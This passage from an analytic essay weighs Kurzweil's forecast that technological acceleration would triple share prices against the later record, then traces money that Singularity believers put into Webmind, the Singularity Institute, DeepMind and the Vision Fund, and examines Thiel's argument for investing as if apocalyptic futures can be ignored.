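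But he was predicting far more than two extra points. If growth starts at 4 per cent and doubles every decade, it reaches 8 per cent in the second decade, which is above the 7 per cent discount rate. From then on, each dividend is worth more today than the one before it, and the sum has no limit. Finney had arrived at this infinite price in 1997. The price is finite only if the acceleration ends at some point. The table gives the value of the same share, at the same discount rate, if growth doubles each decade for a while and then returns to 4 per cent for good.

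| Growth in successive decades, before returning to 4 per cent | Value of the share today |
|---|---|
| 4 per cent throughout | $100 |
| 4, then 8 per cent | $130 |
| 4, 8, then 16 per cent | $271 |
| 4, 8, 16, then 32 per cent | $1,800 |
| Doubling every decade for ever | No limit |

The price roughly triples if growth accelerates until about 2030 and then returns to its old rate. If the acceleration ends ten years earlier, the gain is only 30 per cent, and if it ends ten years later, the price rises eighteenfold. The result depends almost entirely on the end date, but Kurzweil did not expect technology to reach its physical limits in this century.

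The rest of the essay doesn't settle how Kurzweil arrived at the tripling. He attributes it to "my models", but the only model he sets out in equations is for the growth of computing power, and it contains no dividends, discount rate or time horizon.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil repeated the argument with larger sums. He put the value of the world's stock markets at $40 trillion, so a tripling would add $80 trillion. An investor's blog post, *What If--Just What If--the Singularity Really IS Near?* (2006), gives the assumptions behind the figure as additional growth of 2 per cent for 20 years and a discount rate of 6 per cent.

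These assumptions are much more modest than a growth rate that doubles every decade, and they do not triple share prices. Two extra points of growth for 20 years would make dividends about 49 per cent higher than otherwise, so prices could rise by no more than about half, or $20 trillion on a $40 trillion market. The same figures do give exactly a tripling if the extra growth lasts for ever and dividends would otherwise have grown by 3 per cent a year, because the gap between r and g then shrinks from three points to one. Kurzweil may have treated a temporary gain as a permanent one.

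### Who gets the benefit?

Even permanently faster growth might not raise share prices, because it should also raise the discount rate, as McCluskey had told Finney in 1997. If growth and the discount rate rise equally, the price stays the same.

Kurzweil knew of the problem by 2005. In the book, he in effect withdrew the tripling figure a page after giving it. A character from the year 2048 tells him that the public did come to believe in acceleration, but that this did little for share prices because the discount rate rose too. A second character, from 2104, replies that prices did rise somewhat, but did not triple as Kurzweil had promised.

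The blog post *What If--Just What If--the Singularity Really IS Near?* objected to the withdrawal on the grounds that investors demand higher returns when profits become less certain, whereas accelerating growth would make profits more predictable. This is reasonable for the part of the discount rate that compensates investors for risk. But another part compensates them for waiting, and that part should rise with expected growth.

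Another problem is that g in the formula is the growth of dividends on shares that people can buy today, which may be much slower than the growth of the economy if the gains go to customers. Kurzweil's own evidence suggests that they do. Speech recognition software cost $5,000 in 1985, and far better software cost $50 in 2000. Faster progress also made existing products lose their value sooner. Kurzweil recalled that his company, which sold such software, could charge only about a quarter of the full price for the previous version and could not even give away the one before that.

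The gains may also go to companies that have not yet sold shares to the public. Google was still private in early 2001 and Facebook did not exist, and each later became worth more than a trillion dollars. Someone who owned every listed share in 2001 would have had to pay extra for a stake in either. If total profits grow by 6 per cent a year but newcomers take so much that dividends on the old shares grow by only 4 per cent, the old shares are still worth $100. Kurzweil conceded part of this in 2005, when he warned an imaginary investor that nobody can tell from smooth trends in technology which competitors will win.

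Peter McCluskey, who by then was writing a blog about investing, gave the book a mixed review, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He agreed that extrapolating trends such as Moore's law works better than most ways of forecasting, but he was not convinced that Kurzweil could tell hype from value in current projects. He also called the remarks on deflation "confused and irrelevant". He did not explain why, but Kurzweil applied the word to the falling price of any product, while economists use it for a general fall in prices, which they fear because it makes debts harder to repay.

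### A kinder reading

The economist Arnold Kling took the theory more seriously. In *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) suggested that it might help to solve the long-standing equity premium puzzle. Shares have historically earned much more than bonds and other fixed-interest investments, and economists wonder why investors did not move more of their money into shares, which would have narrowed the gap. Kling reasoned that if growth accelerates while investors extrapolate in a straight line, they will always expect too little from shares. Once they learned to forecast properly, share prices would jump, and after that shares would earn little more than bonds.

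This argument is better than Kurzweil's own because it starts from a real pattern in past returns and does not depend on a particular figure for the jump. But it works only if growth repeatedly exceeded expectations, and US income per person has grown fairly steadily, at about 2 per cent a year, since the late 19th century. Anyone who extrapolated that rate would have been about right. Investors may have underestimated shares for other reasons, such as fear of another depression, but then acceleration does not explain the puzzle.

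Kling also turned the theory into testable forecasts. If innovation doubles every decade, he reasoned, productivity growth should too. He put it at 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005, which implied 7 per cent in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. An average income of $35,000 would then grow to more than $250,000 in 20 years, and worries about government debt or the cost of pensions would look trivial. He hoped for this outcome but was still uncomfortable with the government running up obligations.

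His readers on Econlib (2005) were mostly sceptical. Barkley Rosser pointed out that faster innovation need not mean faster productivity growth, because each new invention may add less than the last. He wrote that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades while productivity growth had changed only slightly. Curt Gardner noted that computers had become far cheaper since 1970 but that housing and basic medical care had probably become more expensive. Robert Schwartz expected the American economy to keep growing at about its past rates for many years.

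### The forecasts and the record

For the first few years, productivity grew much as Kurzweil had predicted. Kling cited a Federal Reserve article that put its growth at just over 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and about 3.8 per cent from 2001 to 2004. The Fed also made the interest rate cuts that Kurzweil wanted, from 6.5 per cent at the start of 2001 to 1 per cent by the middle of 2003. Yet the S&P 500 fell by more than a third between early 2001 and October 2002. An investor who had correctly predicted both changes, and bought shares because of them, would still have lost money for years.

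The acceleration then ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that labour productivity outside farming grew by 1.5 per cent a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019, and by 2.1 per cent a year, the same as the average since 1947, from then until the middle of 2026. Output per hour rose by roughly 40 per cent in the twenty years after Kling's essay, whereas he had projected that it would rise more than sevenfold. According to Kling, the trustees of Social Security had been assuming productivity growth of 1.6 per cent, which he thought Kurzweil would find "ludicrously pessimistic", but their forecast was close to what happened.

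Manufacturing, the source of some of Kurzweil's most impressive figures, did worst. He had cited factory productivity growth of 4.4 per cent a year from 1995 to 1999. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing productivity grew 0.1 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown 0.4 per cent a year since.

Productivity growth has recently shown signs of a revival. The analysis *Q1 2026* puts the current trend at 2.5 per cent a year, up from less than 2 per cent between 2009 and 2019, and says that it would rival the boom of 1997 to 2005 if it continued. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, total factor productivity, which measures how much companies produce from a given combination of labour and capital, grew by 1.0 per cent a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6 per cent in the previous business cycle. But 2.5 per cent is about the rate Kurzweil started from,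 and doubling every decade would have taken it to nearly 14 per cent by 2025.

Output as a whole did not accelerate either. US growth averaged about 3.4 per cent a year in the 1990s and less than 2 per cent in each of the next two decades. The statistics surely miss some improvements in quality, as Kurzweil could reply, but his forecast could hold only if the growth they miss had risen from about one percentage point a year in 2000 to more than ten now.

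His forecast about recessions was right at first. The recession that started in March 2001 lasted eight months and hardly reduced output. The next, from December 2007 to June 2009, was the longest since the 1930s, and output fell by about 4 per cent. Kurzweil had expected better information to prevent gluts of unsold goods, but this recession came from problems with housing loans and banks. The pandemic recession of 2020 lasted only two months but was deep.

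He was partly right about e-commerce. Amazon's shares lost more than half their value in 2001, recovered as the company became profitable, and passed their 1999 peak in October 2009. Companies that ran online marketplaces for businesses did much worse, and Commerce One, one of the best known, went bankrupt in 2004. Kurzweil (2006) later argued that the boom and bust had been "strictly a capital market phenomenon", since e-commerce had kept growing and was by then worth a trillion dollars. That is a good defence of his view of technology, but it undermines the argument about share prices, because if sales can grow smoothly while shares soar and collapse, an investor who forecasts sales correctly still doesn't know what to pay for the shares.

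The S&P 500 did eventually triple, around the beginning of 2021. Ten years after the essay, the index was roughly where it had started, so the push that Kurzweil expected within several years never came. The later rise came mainly from higher profits, whereas Kurzweil thought that prices should triple because investors would change their minds about the future. That would have made shares three times as expensive relative to current profits. Shiller's ratio of prices to past earnings, which was about 35 in early 2001, would have had to pass 100. Instead, it fell to 13 in March 2009 and was around 40 at the end of 2025, when the index was at about five times its 2001 level.

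## Which companies and institutes were paid for by people who expected the Singularity?

Kurzweil's argument did not move share prices, but between 1997 and 2010 several people who expected the Singularity put money into it directly, by founding a company or supporting an institute. At most of the companies, only the founder had the Singularity in mind, while the backers were investing in a trading system or the internet boom. The gifts to the Singularity Institute are the clearest cases of people giving money because of the Singularity. Two of its donors were also early investors in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014.

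### Webmind

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had worked at universities in Australia and New Zealand, wanted to build the first truly intelligent computer program. It would read everything on the internet and post its own discoveries there, and he expected this to turn the network into a "global brain". This resembles one of Vinge's four routes, the computer network that wakes up. Goertzel's company began in August 1997 as Intelligenesis and later became Webmind. *Digital Intuition*, by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, gives the business case in one sentence: whichever company owned the internet's intelligence would own the largest share of the internet economy.

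In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, written a week after the company closed, Goertzel (2001) described how he had funded it. Venture capitalists turned him down at first. In early 1998 the family of his co-founder Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, put in enough money for a few months. The founders planned to live on income from a simpler product until the thinking machine was ready. That product, the Market Predictor, read the news and forecast financial markets.

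A column in the Wall Street Journal then brought in cash from wealthy readers, a friend made a large loan, and in early 1999 a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested. More than once, the money reached the bank a couple of hours before the pay cheques went out. Yet that year the venture capitalists urged the founders to take more money than they wanted. Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange trading at the Swiss bank UBS, became chief executive in mid-1999 and brought in his own and his friends' money. Goertzel doesn't say how much the company raised in total.

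Few of Webmind's investors were paying for the Singularity. Goertzel names two psychologist friends among the handful who understood the project. He thought the rest invested because "we looked like really smart people doing really cool stuff" in the middle of a bubble. A partner in the Chicago firm used to recommend Webmind as a "cocktail party investment", meaning that investors would either become incredibly rich if the machine worked or have an interesting swindle to tell people about if it failed.

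The staff grew from six founders to 130. Sixty of them worked in Brazil under Cassio Pennachin, whom Goertzel had hired as a 21-year-old student after he offered to work unpaid for a month. The program was a population of small agents that looked for patterns in data and in one another. The first design relied mostly on the agents' interaction to produce intelligence. When that proved too weak, the team added specialised modules for reasoning, language, learning and motivation, and the Brazilians rewrote the core to hold them.

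The first version with every module working together ran at the start of 2001. It had over 750,000 lines of code and hundreds of settings that could be tuned only by experiment, and it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to start teaching it. Even so, in March 2001 Goertzel estimated that a program capable of highly intelligent conversation was one to three years away, and that a version able to improve its own code would follow one to three years later. On that schedule, something like Good's intelligence explosion would have begun between 2003 and 2007.

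Meanwhile the company had little to sell. The Market Predictor had few buyers, because hardly anyone believes a stranger who claims to predict the markets. The team turned to a program that sorted documents into categories. By Goertzel's account it was 98 per cent accurate, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for rival products, but it had only a few customers, including the American office of a Swiss bank and some internet companies that were soon in trouble themselves.

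In the summer of 2000 an overseas media company agreed to invest in Webmind, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation. Webmind had most of a replacement deal in place when a minor scandal about one of the investors reached the news, and it lost much of the funding. The company closed on 2 April 2001. Its programmers in Brazil, who had only a vague idea of the trouble, learned from a short email that it was their last day.

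Goertzel blamed bad luck and bad preparation. The company had hired too many scientists and too few marketers, spent weeks helping customers without charging them, and never found an attractive product to spin off from the research. He also thought that nobody can run creative research like a business, and that he could probably have raised enough money for five years in 1998 if he had known to ask.

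Goertzel was blunter in June, when he was looking for money again. Webmind "never had a credible business model", he told SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, in *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel 2001). In 1999 the company had switched from financial prediction to internet software because investors valued financial funds at twice their earnings and internet companies at "infinity times earnings". The boom therefore paid for Webmind but also drew it away from the product that Goertzel considered excellent and towards one that hardly anyone bought.

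These explanations give little weight to whether the company could have built a thinking machine. Better salespeople might have saved the company, but they would not have given it one. Five years of funding would have lasted until 2003, and Goertzel worked on related designs for many years after that without producing the program he had promised.

In his June message, Goertzel invited people who shared his beliefs to invest between $1,000 and $1 million in Cognitive Bioscience, a new company that would analyse genetic data. He had just spoken to many of them at an Extropian conference. He said the company would help to achieve the Singularity because profits from biology would pay for more ambitious work on AI. He had not needed such an argument in 1999, when investors would fund almost anyone.

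### Zyvex and FatKat

James Von Ehr founded Zyvex near Dallas in 1997 to develop the nanotechnology that Drexler had described. He had sold his software company, Altsys, to Macromedia two years earlier and funded Zyvex largely with his own money, so he did not need the small investors whom Yudkowsky wanted it to accept. His long-term goal was an assembler, a machine that builds objects atom by atom. In 2001 an American government agency agreed to share the cost of a $25 million project, led by Zyvex, to automate assembly at a scale larger than atoms. Zyvex later sold instruments for handling tiny samples under a microscope, as well as carbon nanotubes for strengthening materials. Von Ehr was funding Drexler's radical vision of the future, but Bostrom and Vinge had both denied that nanotechnology alone would bring a Singularity.

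In 1999 Kurzweil founded FatKat, short for Financial Accelerating Transactions from Kurzweil Adaptive Technologies. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy clients, and the goal was to have it run entirely by an AI that would monitor and correct itself. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, reported that the fund had been trading for only about a year. Its backers included Mike Brown, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; Michael Marks, who had run the electronics manufacturer Flextronics; and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had co-founded Sun Microsystems with Bill Joy.

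When O'Keefe asked Khosla why he had invested, Khosla called Kurzweil "one of the best pattern-recognition people in the world" and didn't mention the Singularity. Brown had put money into several of Kurzweil's businesses and praised how he ran them. Kurzweil's model was the mathematician James Simons, whose Medallion fund had earned 36 per cent a year after fees since 1988 by finding small regularities in prices. Kurzweil hoped to do the same with currencies and shares, using methods he had developed to recognise speech. He refused to tell O'Keefe how his own fund was doing, citing securities rules.

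FatKat also had little to do with Kurzweil's 2001 argument. Anyone who believed share prices should triple could have bought an index fund and waited. FatKat looked for patterns it could exploit whether the market rose or fell, a strategy that would pay equally well if the Singularity never came.

### The Singularity Institute's first donors

Yudkowsky had hoped in 1999 to attract "Internet tycoons", and he soon found a modest one. In June 2000 Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that he had founded and sold Hypermart, which provided free websites for small businesses. He had given $10,000 each to More's Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, and he was now paying for Yudkowsky's research "indefinitely". In July he, Yudkowsky and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta. Stoeckel and Atkins married at about that time. They had met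 on the Extropians list, according to her post *Introducing another Atkins* (Sabine Atkins, 2000).

At least a large part of the money therefore came from an internet company. InternetNews' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998) confirms that Go2Net, which owned a network of websites, bought Hypermart in August 1998. Hypermart had 60,000 member businesses and was adding 400 a day. Go2Net did not disclose the price, but it accounted for the purchase as a "pooling of interests", which American rules allowed only when the buyer paid almost entirely in its own shares. Hypermart's owners received internet shares about a year and a half before such shares peaked.

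The Singularity was plainly the reason for this gift. According to a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, the new institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building a seed AI. In October 2000 Atkins wrote to the Extropians that Yudkowsky meant a friendly Singularity, and that without discussions like theirs, AI researchers would be more likely to do something "clueless" that ended badly.

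The institute began to accept donations from the public on 8 April 2001, six days after Webmind closed, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was a tiny fraction of Webmind's size. The Atkinses paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free in a property they owned. If that rate never changed, his fellowship had cost them about $55,000 in cash by November 2002. That month they announced that they could give no more because of a long series of personal financial problems. They didn't say whether the crash was to blame. Atkins had recommended a Nasdaq fund in June 2000, and technology shares had collapsed since then, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

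Yudkowsky needed a new patron, and in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (2002) he explained why he did not expect one of the large foundations to help. He wrote that their areas of interest were too narrow, they took months to decide, and their committee members were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He thought the best prospects were rich individuals, or small foundations whose founders could decide quickly without answering to anyone. The institute did go on to survive on support from such donors.

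For the next three years the institute ran on small donations. Its donors were mainly transhumanists and futurists who considered a rogue AI a greater threat than nuclear or biological weapons, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of the institute's Wikipedia article from that time. A campaign in 2004 raised $35,000 in three months. In February 2005 the institute moved to Silicon Valley, where dozens of its supporters lived.

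### Thiel, the Summits and a university

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, became the patron Yudkowsky had been looking for. His reasons were part of a wider theory about the Singularity and investing. Between December 2005 and February 2006 he matched other people's gifts to the institute up to $100,000, then joined its board of advisers. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings, shows that he gave $125,000 in 2007. Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000 that year. Together the three gave $323,000, most of the support the institute received that year. Thiel's gifts eventually totaled more than $1 million.

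Thiel and Kurzweil also helped the institute start the Singularity Summit, a conference of scientists, entrepreneurs and futurists held every year from 2006 to 2012. The first took place at Stanford, like Hofstadter's symposium six years earlier. The Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for tickets and accept sponsors. The 2007 meeting cost about $102,000, and by 2010 the conference brought in slightly more than it cost.

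The institute was still small enough that a single theft could seriously harm it. In 2009 it reported that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007. In February 2011 its staff gave GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, a list of four full-time salaries, which ranged from $36,000 to about $80,000 for Yudkowsky and totaled roughly $226,000.

GiveWell became interested in the institute because some of its readers were, and its *Singularity Summit* (June 2010) mentioned several requests for an opinion. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, published a long critique questioning whether the institute's speculative work would achieve anything measurable. But Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky went on to lead, gave the institute $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020. The second grant was more than twenty times what the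 three large donors had given in 2007. By then the institute had sold the Summit and dropped "Singularity" from its name, and its new backers were paying to reduce the risks of AI rather than to bring about the Singularity.

Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who had created the X Prize for private spaceflight, had founded the university in 2008. Diamandis told O'Keefe in 2007 that the Singularity was "completely obvious" to anyone who stopped to think about it. The university was unaccredited and operated from NASA's Ames research centre in Silicon Valley. Its founding executive director, Salim Ismail, had run a Yahoo incubator, according to his Wellfound profile. Google was among the first sponsors, and students paid $25,000 for the first summer course in 2009.

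Fees and sponsorship are weaker evidence of belief in the Singularity than gifts, because a student or an executive could take a course on robotics and biotechnology, and meet useful people there, without expecting machines to surpass humanity by 2045. The founders had divided the idea into parts that people would buy whether or not they accepted all of it.

### The first money for DeepMind

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had ties to several of these organisations. He worked for Goertzel at Webmind around 2000 and was later at a2i2, an AI company run by the Extropian Peter Voss, according to an autobiographical essay, *The Future Is Extropian* (2025). Legg has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* helped convince him that human-level AI was coming within decades. In 2008 the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute awarded him a $10,000 prize for his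 doctoral research on machine superintelligence.

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build general AI and had no product to sell. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at that August's Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where they hoped to meet Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel. By Hassabis's account, he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess instead of making a pitch, and Thiel invited the founders back the next day. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, then put in about £1.4 million, the company's first large investment.

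Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, also invested early in DeepMind. He probably feared that superhuman AI might destroy humanity, and so had accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument, before he invested, because he and Edwin Evans were already matching gifts to the Singularity Institute up to $125,000 in December 2010, within months of DeepMind's founding. Fortune (2020), however, reported that the experience of investing in DeepMind first gave him this fear.

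DeepMind is the strongest case of belief in the Singularity influencing an investment. A founder who expected superhuman AI met the main investor at a conference on the subject, whose organisers that investor had been funding for years. But believers were not the only backers. Horizons Ventures, the investment firm of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing, also invested, and Google had ordinary commercial reasons to buy the company, for which it paid a reported $650 million in January 2014.

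Google also covered DeepMind's much larger later costs. In 2019 alone, its parent company forgave £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts, almost 800 times Thiel's first cheque. Goertzel had wished for five years of funding, but DeepMind needed money from believers in the Singularity for less than four before Google, with its enormous profits, took over.

Hagey's title gives Thiel and Yudkowsky too much credit, because the neural networks behind modern AI came mainly from university researchers who had worked on them since the 1980s. Without Thiel, though, DeepMind might have started later or not at all. DeepMind's progress also worried people in Silicon Valley, and by Hagey's account, Thiel's conversations about it with Sam Altman contributed to the idea of OpenAI.

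Such small sums could matter because a private company needs only a few willing investors. Thiel could back DeepMind even if every other investor thought general AI was nonsense. A believer who bought Intel shares in 2000 had no comparable influence, because millions of other people were setting the price. None of the money went to Intel either, which was one of the objections Yudkowsky raised to such purchases in 1997.

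The alliance between Thiel and Yudkowsky did not last. Yudkowsky came to think that advanced AI would probably kill everyone and campaigned to halt its development. According to Gizmodo, Thiel said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a "Luddite who wants to stop all science", and named Yudkowsky as an example.

### The Vision Fund

One believer did control enough money to affect whole markets. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, told a telecoms conference in Barcelona in February 2017 that he expected the Singularity within thirty years. He said this was why he was in a hurry to raise and invest money. Three months later his Vision Fund announced commitments of $93 billion, more than any technology fund before it.

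Son linked the fund to the Singularity, but most of the money came from others. SoftBank committed $28 billion, while Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund committed $45 billion and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala $15 billion. Both governments were trying to make their economies less dependent on oil. As at Webmind, the outside investors had their own reasons for funding a man who envisioned superhuman machines.

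The fund's purchases would also have made sense to someone who had never heard of the Singularity. Son's fund spent heavily on Uber, the food delivery company DoorDash and the office rental company WeWork. WeWork nearly collapsed in 2019, which contributed to the fund's loss of about $18 billion in the year to March 2020. The fund had also owned nearly 5 per cent of the chipmaker Nvidia, but sold that stake for about $3.3 billion in early 2019. The stake would have been worth well over $100 billion by the end of 2025.

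## How did Peter Thiel propose to invest in the Singularity?

Thiel proposed ignoring every future in which markets cease to exist and buying whatever would prosper most in the others. He made this argument in a September 2007 talk at the Singularity Summit, "Financial markets and the Singularity", and again in *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, an essay that the Hoover Institution (2008) published. The reasoning is nearly the same in both, but the talk is about the Singularity, while the essay is mainly about globalisation, the merging of the world into a single market, and mentions "murderous robots" only in a list of ways the world might end.

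Thiel used the word "Singularity" loosely. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interview recorded at the Summit, he described it as change so fast that people can no longer extrapolate from the past. He thought computers, enhanced humans, biotechnology or nanotechnology might bring it about. He would not put a probability on it, because it could happen only once. He compared it to a communist revolution, which he said nobody in the early 20th century could have given odds on, though people would have been wise to worry about one.

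### Only the worlds that survive

Thiel thought extreme futures, both good and bad, were much more likely than people believed, and so too likely for an investor to ignore, according to excerpts from the talk that the writer Ben Casnocha posted a year later. A good Singularity would bring the biggest boom ever, while a bad one would "blow up the whole world" and leave nothing to invest in.

An investor who correctly bets on the bad outcome cannot collect, because nobody is left to pay and there is nothing to buy. If the bet is wrong, the investor misses the boom. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* quotes Thiel telling the audience that even a correct prophet of doom would "not make a lot of money". The essay extends this argument to disasters that people survive by defining a "secular apocalypse" as a world where capitalism fails, which includes wars and crises that push rich countries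 into fascism or anarchy.

Thiel illustrated the argument with a share that will be worth $100 if globalisation succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the chance of success is one in ten, the share is worth $10 on average, but it is worth $100 in every outcome its owner survives. Thiel asked whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, or even any price up to $100. He did not answer directly, but said that investors who saw no alternative might push prices to extremes.

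The share's value depends on what else the buyer could do with the money. A saver who keeps $50 in a bank loses it in the ruin and has only $50 if all goes well, so for a saver the share is a good buy at any price below $100. But someone who spends the $50 on a holiday enjoys it either way, and compared with spending, the share is worth only about $10. If most people saw nine chances in ten of ruin, they would spend, and banks would have to promise about $100 for every $10 deposited to attract any savings. At that interest rate, the share would be worth about $10 to a saver too. Thiel left out that a high risk of ruin is also a reason to save less.

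Thiel suggested selling catastrophe insurance as another way to make the same bet. The insurer collects premiums as long as the world survives, and if a disaster is too big to pay for, nobody is left to make a claim. He found it striking that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had moved into this business. A post on the blog Information Processing called the talk "goofy" but found the comments on Buffett "quite interesting". In a footnote to the essay, Thiel guessed that after a surprise nuclear bomb, the government would bail out the insurers or cancel part of what they owed.

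The fall of the insurer AIG tested this guess within months. AIG had sold protection against defaults on mortgage securities, and in September 2008 the US government rescued it. Markets survived and the policies were paid, but the government took almost 80 per cent of the company and the shareholders lost nearly everything.

In the talk, Thiel also predicted that a single company or team would "take over the whole world" and become more valuable than all the others combined. An investor would have to own a piece of it, or of something that would rise in value with it. Axios suggests San Francisco property as an example of the latter.

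### One transformation, many bubbles

Thiel thought the same odds explained why markets had become so volatile. He counted more booms and bubbles in the previous quarter of a century, from Japan in the 1980s to the internet, housing, China and hedge funds, than in all earlier history, even though the usual theory is that better information should make prices steadier. He argued that these were all one "Great Boom". Investors were betting on a single transformation, the unification of the world by trade and technology, but kept changing their minds about where it would come from.

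Thiel traced the pattern back to 1720, when French speculators bought shares in the Mississippi Company because they expected wealth from Louisiana, which then had only a few thousand French settlers. In the 1920s, investors bought radio companies. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $11 in 1924 to $114 in September 1929, then fell below $3 by 1932. In the late 1980s, people came to believe that Japanese companies might run the planet, and the Tokyo market grew to almost half the value of all the world's shares. In his talk, Thiel added the space boom of the late 1960s, which he described as a bet that whoever controlled outer space would drive the Singularity.

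According to Thiel, the buyers were often right about the transformation but wrong about when it would happen or who would profit. He remarked that by 2007 the land of the old Louisiana Territory was worth more than all of France, although almost none of that wealth had gone to the speculators of 1720.

This led to his most quoted suggestion, that March 2000, which most people remember as the peak of a mass delusion, might also have been "a peak of clarity". In his account, buyers could see that the old economy was doomed over the next 20 or 30 years, and they bet on the internet as the only way out they knew. Thiel repeated the idea in a 2016 interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol and wondered whether something similar was happening in China. He returned to it at the Aspen Institute on 28 June 2024, in remarks quoted by the Investment Office, saying that people in 1999 had been right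 about the internet but that the specific investments had been "incredibly hard to make".

The Nasdaq Composite closed at about 17,730 that day. Someone who had bought the index at its peak in March 2000 had earned 5.3 per cent a year before dividends, roughly the yield on a thirty-year US government bond bought the same day. Berkshire Hathaway, which had kept out of internet shares during the boom, had risen about fifteenfold, or nearly 12 per cent a year. Buyers in March 2000 may have foreseen the future of the internet, but they misjudged what it was worth and were too pessimistic about the old economy.

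Thiel explains in a footnote to his essay why they were wrong to rush to buy "at the very peak of the frenzy". If a story about 20 years of growth is true, an investor can wait a year and still get most of the gain. Anyone who waited until March 2001 could have bought the Nasdaq for about 60 per cent less and would have earned nearly 10 per cent a year by June 2024.

It is also doubtful that many buyers were looking 20 years ahead. In the survey The Christian Science Monitor reported during the boom, investors were confident about the next twelve months. There are also simpler explanations for bubbles. One reader of *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, venture capitalist Fred Wilson's AVC post about the essay, argued that cheap money almost always drives them, and that globalisation is merely the story that goes with it.

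Marginal Revolution's *Peter Thiel on the Great Bubble* gave the essay a more conventional reading in April 2008, describing the situation as a "peso problem", in which small, changing probabilities of total collapse distort asset prices. The term comes from Mexico in the early 1970s, where interest rates stayed above American ones for years although the exchange rate was fixed. Lenders looked irrational until Mexico devalued the peso in 1976. This reading explains the swings better than Thiel's argument. If investors ignored the worlds that end, his share would cost $100 whatever the odds of ruin. If they take ruin into account, a rise in the chance of success from one in ten to two in ten doubles the price from $10 to $20.

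### Shares, gold and three futures

An investor has to consider three outcomes: a boom, ruin, and an ordinary world in which nothing extraordinary happens. Thiel spoke as if there were only the first two. Suppose an investor thinks shares are expensive, and expects $100 in shares to grow to only $110 over twenty years in an ordinary world, while $100 in gold grows to $120. In a boom, the shares would be worth $1,000 and the gold $50, because few people would want gold as a refuge. In ruin, both would be worth nothing.

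| | Ordinary world (60% likely) | Boom (10%) | Ruin (30%) | Average over all three | Average if ruin is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 in shares | $110 | $1,000 | $0 | $166 | $237 |
| $100 in gold | $120 | $50 | $0 | $77 | $110 |

Leaving out ruin means dividing both averages by 0.7, the chance that markets survive, so shares remain a little more than twice as good as gold. Ignoring ruin doesn't change the ranking of any two assets that would both be worthless if it happened.

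The possibility of a boom puts shares ahead of gold. If the investor rules out a boom and moves its 10 per cent probability to the ordinary world, shares are worth $77 on average and gold $84. With these payoffs, even a 0.75 per cent chance of a boom is enough to put shares ahead. The case for shares therefore depends on how large and how likely the boom is, and Thiel had declined to say how likely.

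One of Wilson's readers compared this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a small chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God. The reader thought probabilities gave sensible answers for small changes, but considered thought experiments about the apocalypse a matter for philosophy and religion. Wilson couldn't say whether he accepted Thiel's argument, but he expected it to affect how he thought about valuations.

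### Partial disasters

Another of Wilson's readers objected that markets also have to price "mini-apocalypse" events, larger versions of the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which life goes on more fearfully and less productively. This is a serious problem for the argument. Suppose that only 10 of the example's 30 percentage points represent complete ruin, and the other 20 represent a crisis in which shares fall to $20 and gold rises to $500. Shares are then worth $170 on average and gold $177, so gold is the better investment despite the chance of a boom.

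Thiel's definition of ruin obscures the fact that a country can abolish its stock market without making everything worthless. The Russian Revolution made the shares of St Petersburg investors worthless, but those who had got gold or jewellery out of the country could still sell it in Paris. An investor who can move money abroad or own something useful in a crisis benefits from thinking about disasters.

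The most careful sympathetic reading comes from jacksonw, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as they can. jacksonw doubted that a 2 per cent risk of collapse in a century would distort markets much, and thought that Thiel's approach might need a risk above 10 per cent within an investor's lifetime. jacksonw also noticed a tension between Thiel's examples. Selling catastrophe insurance pays best if there is no catastrophe, but the essay also compares good investments to trees that survive "all but the greatest of fires", which are most valuable if there are fires.

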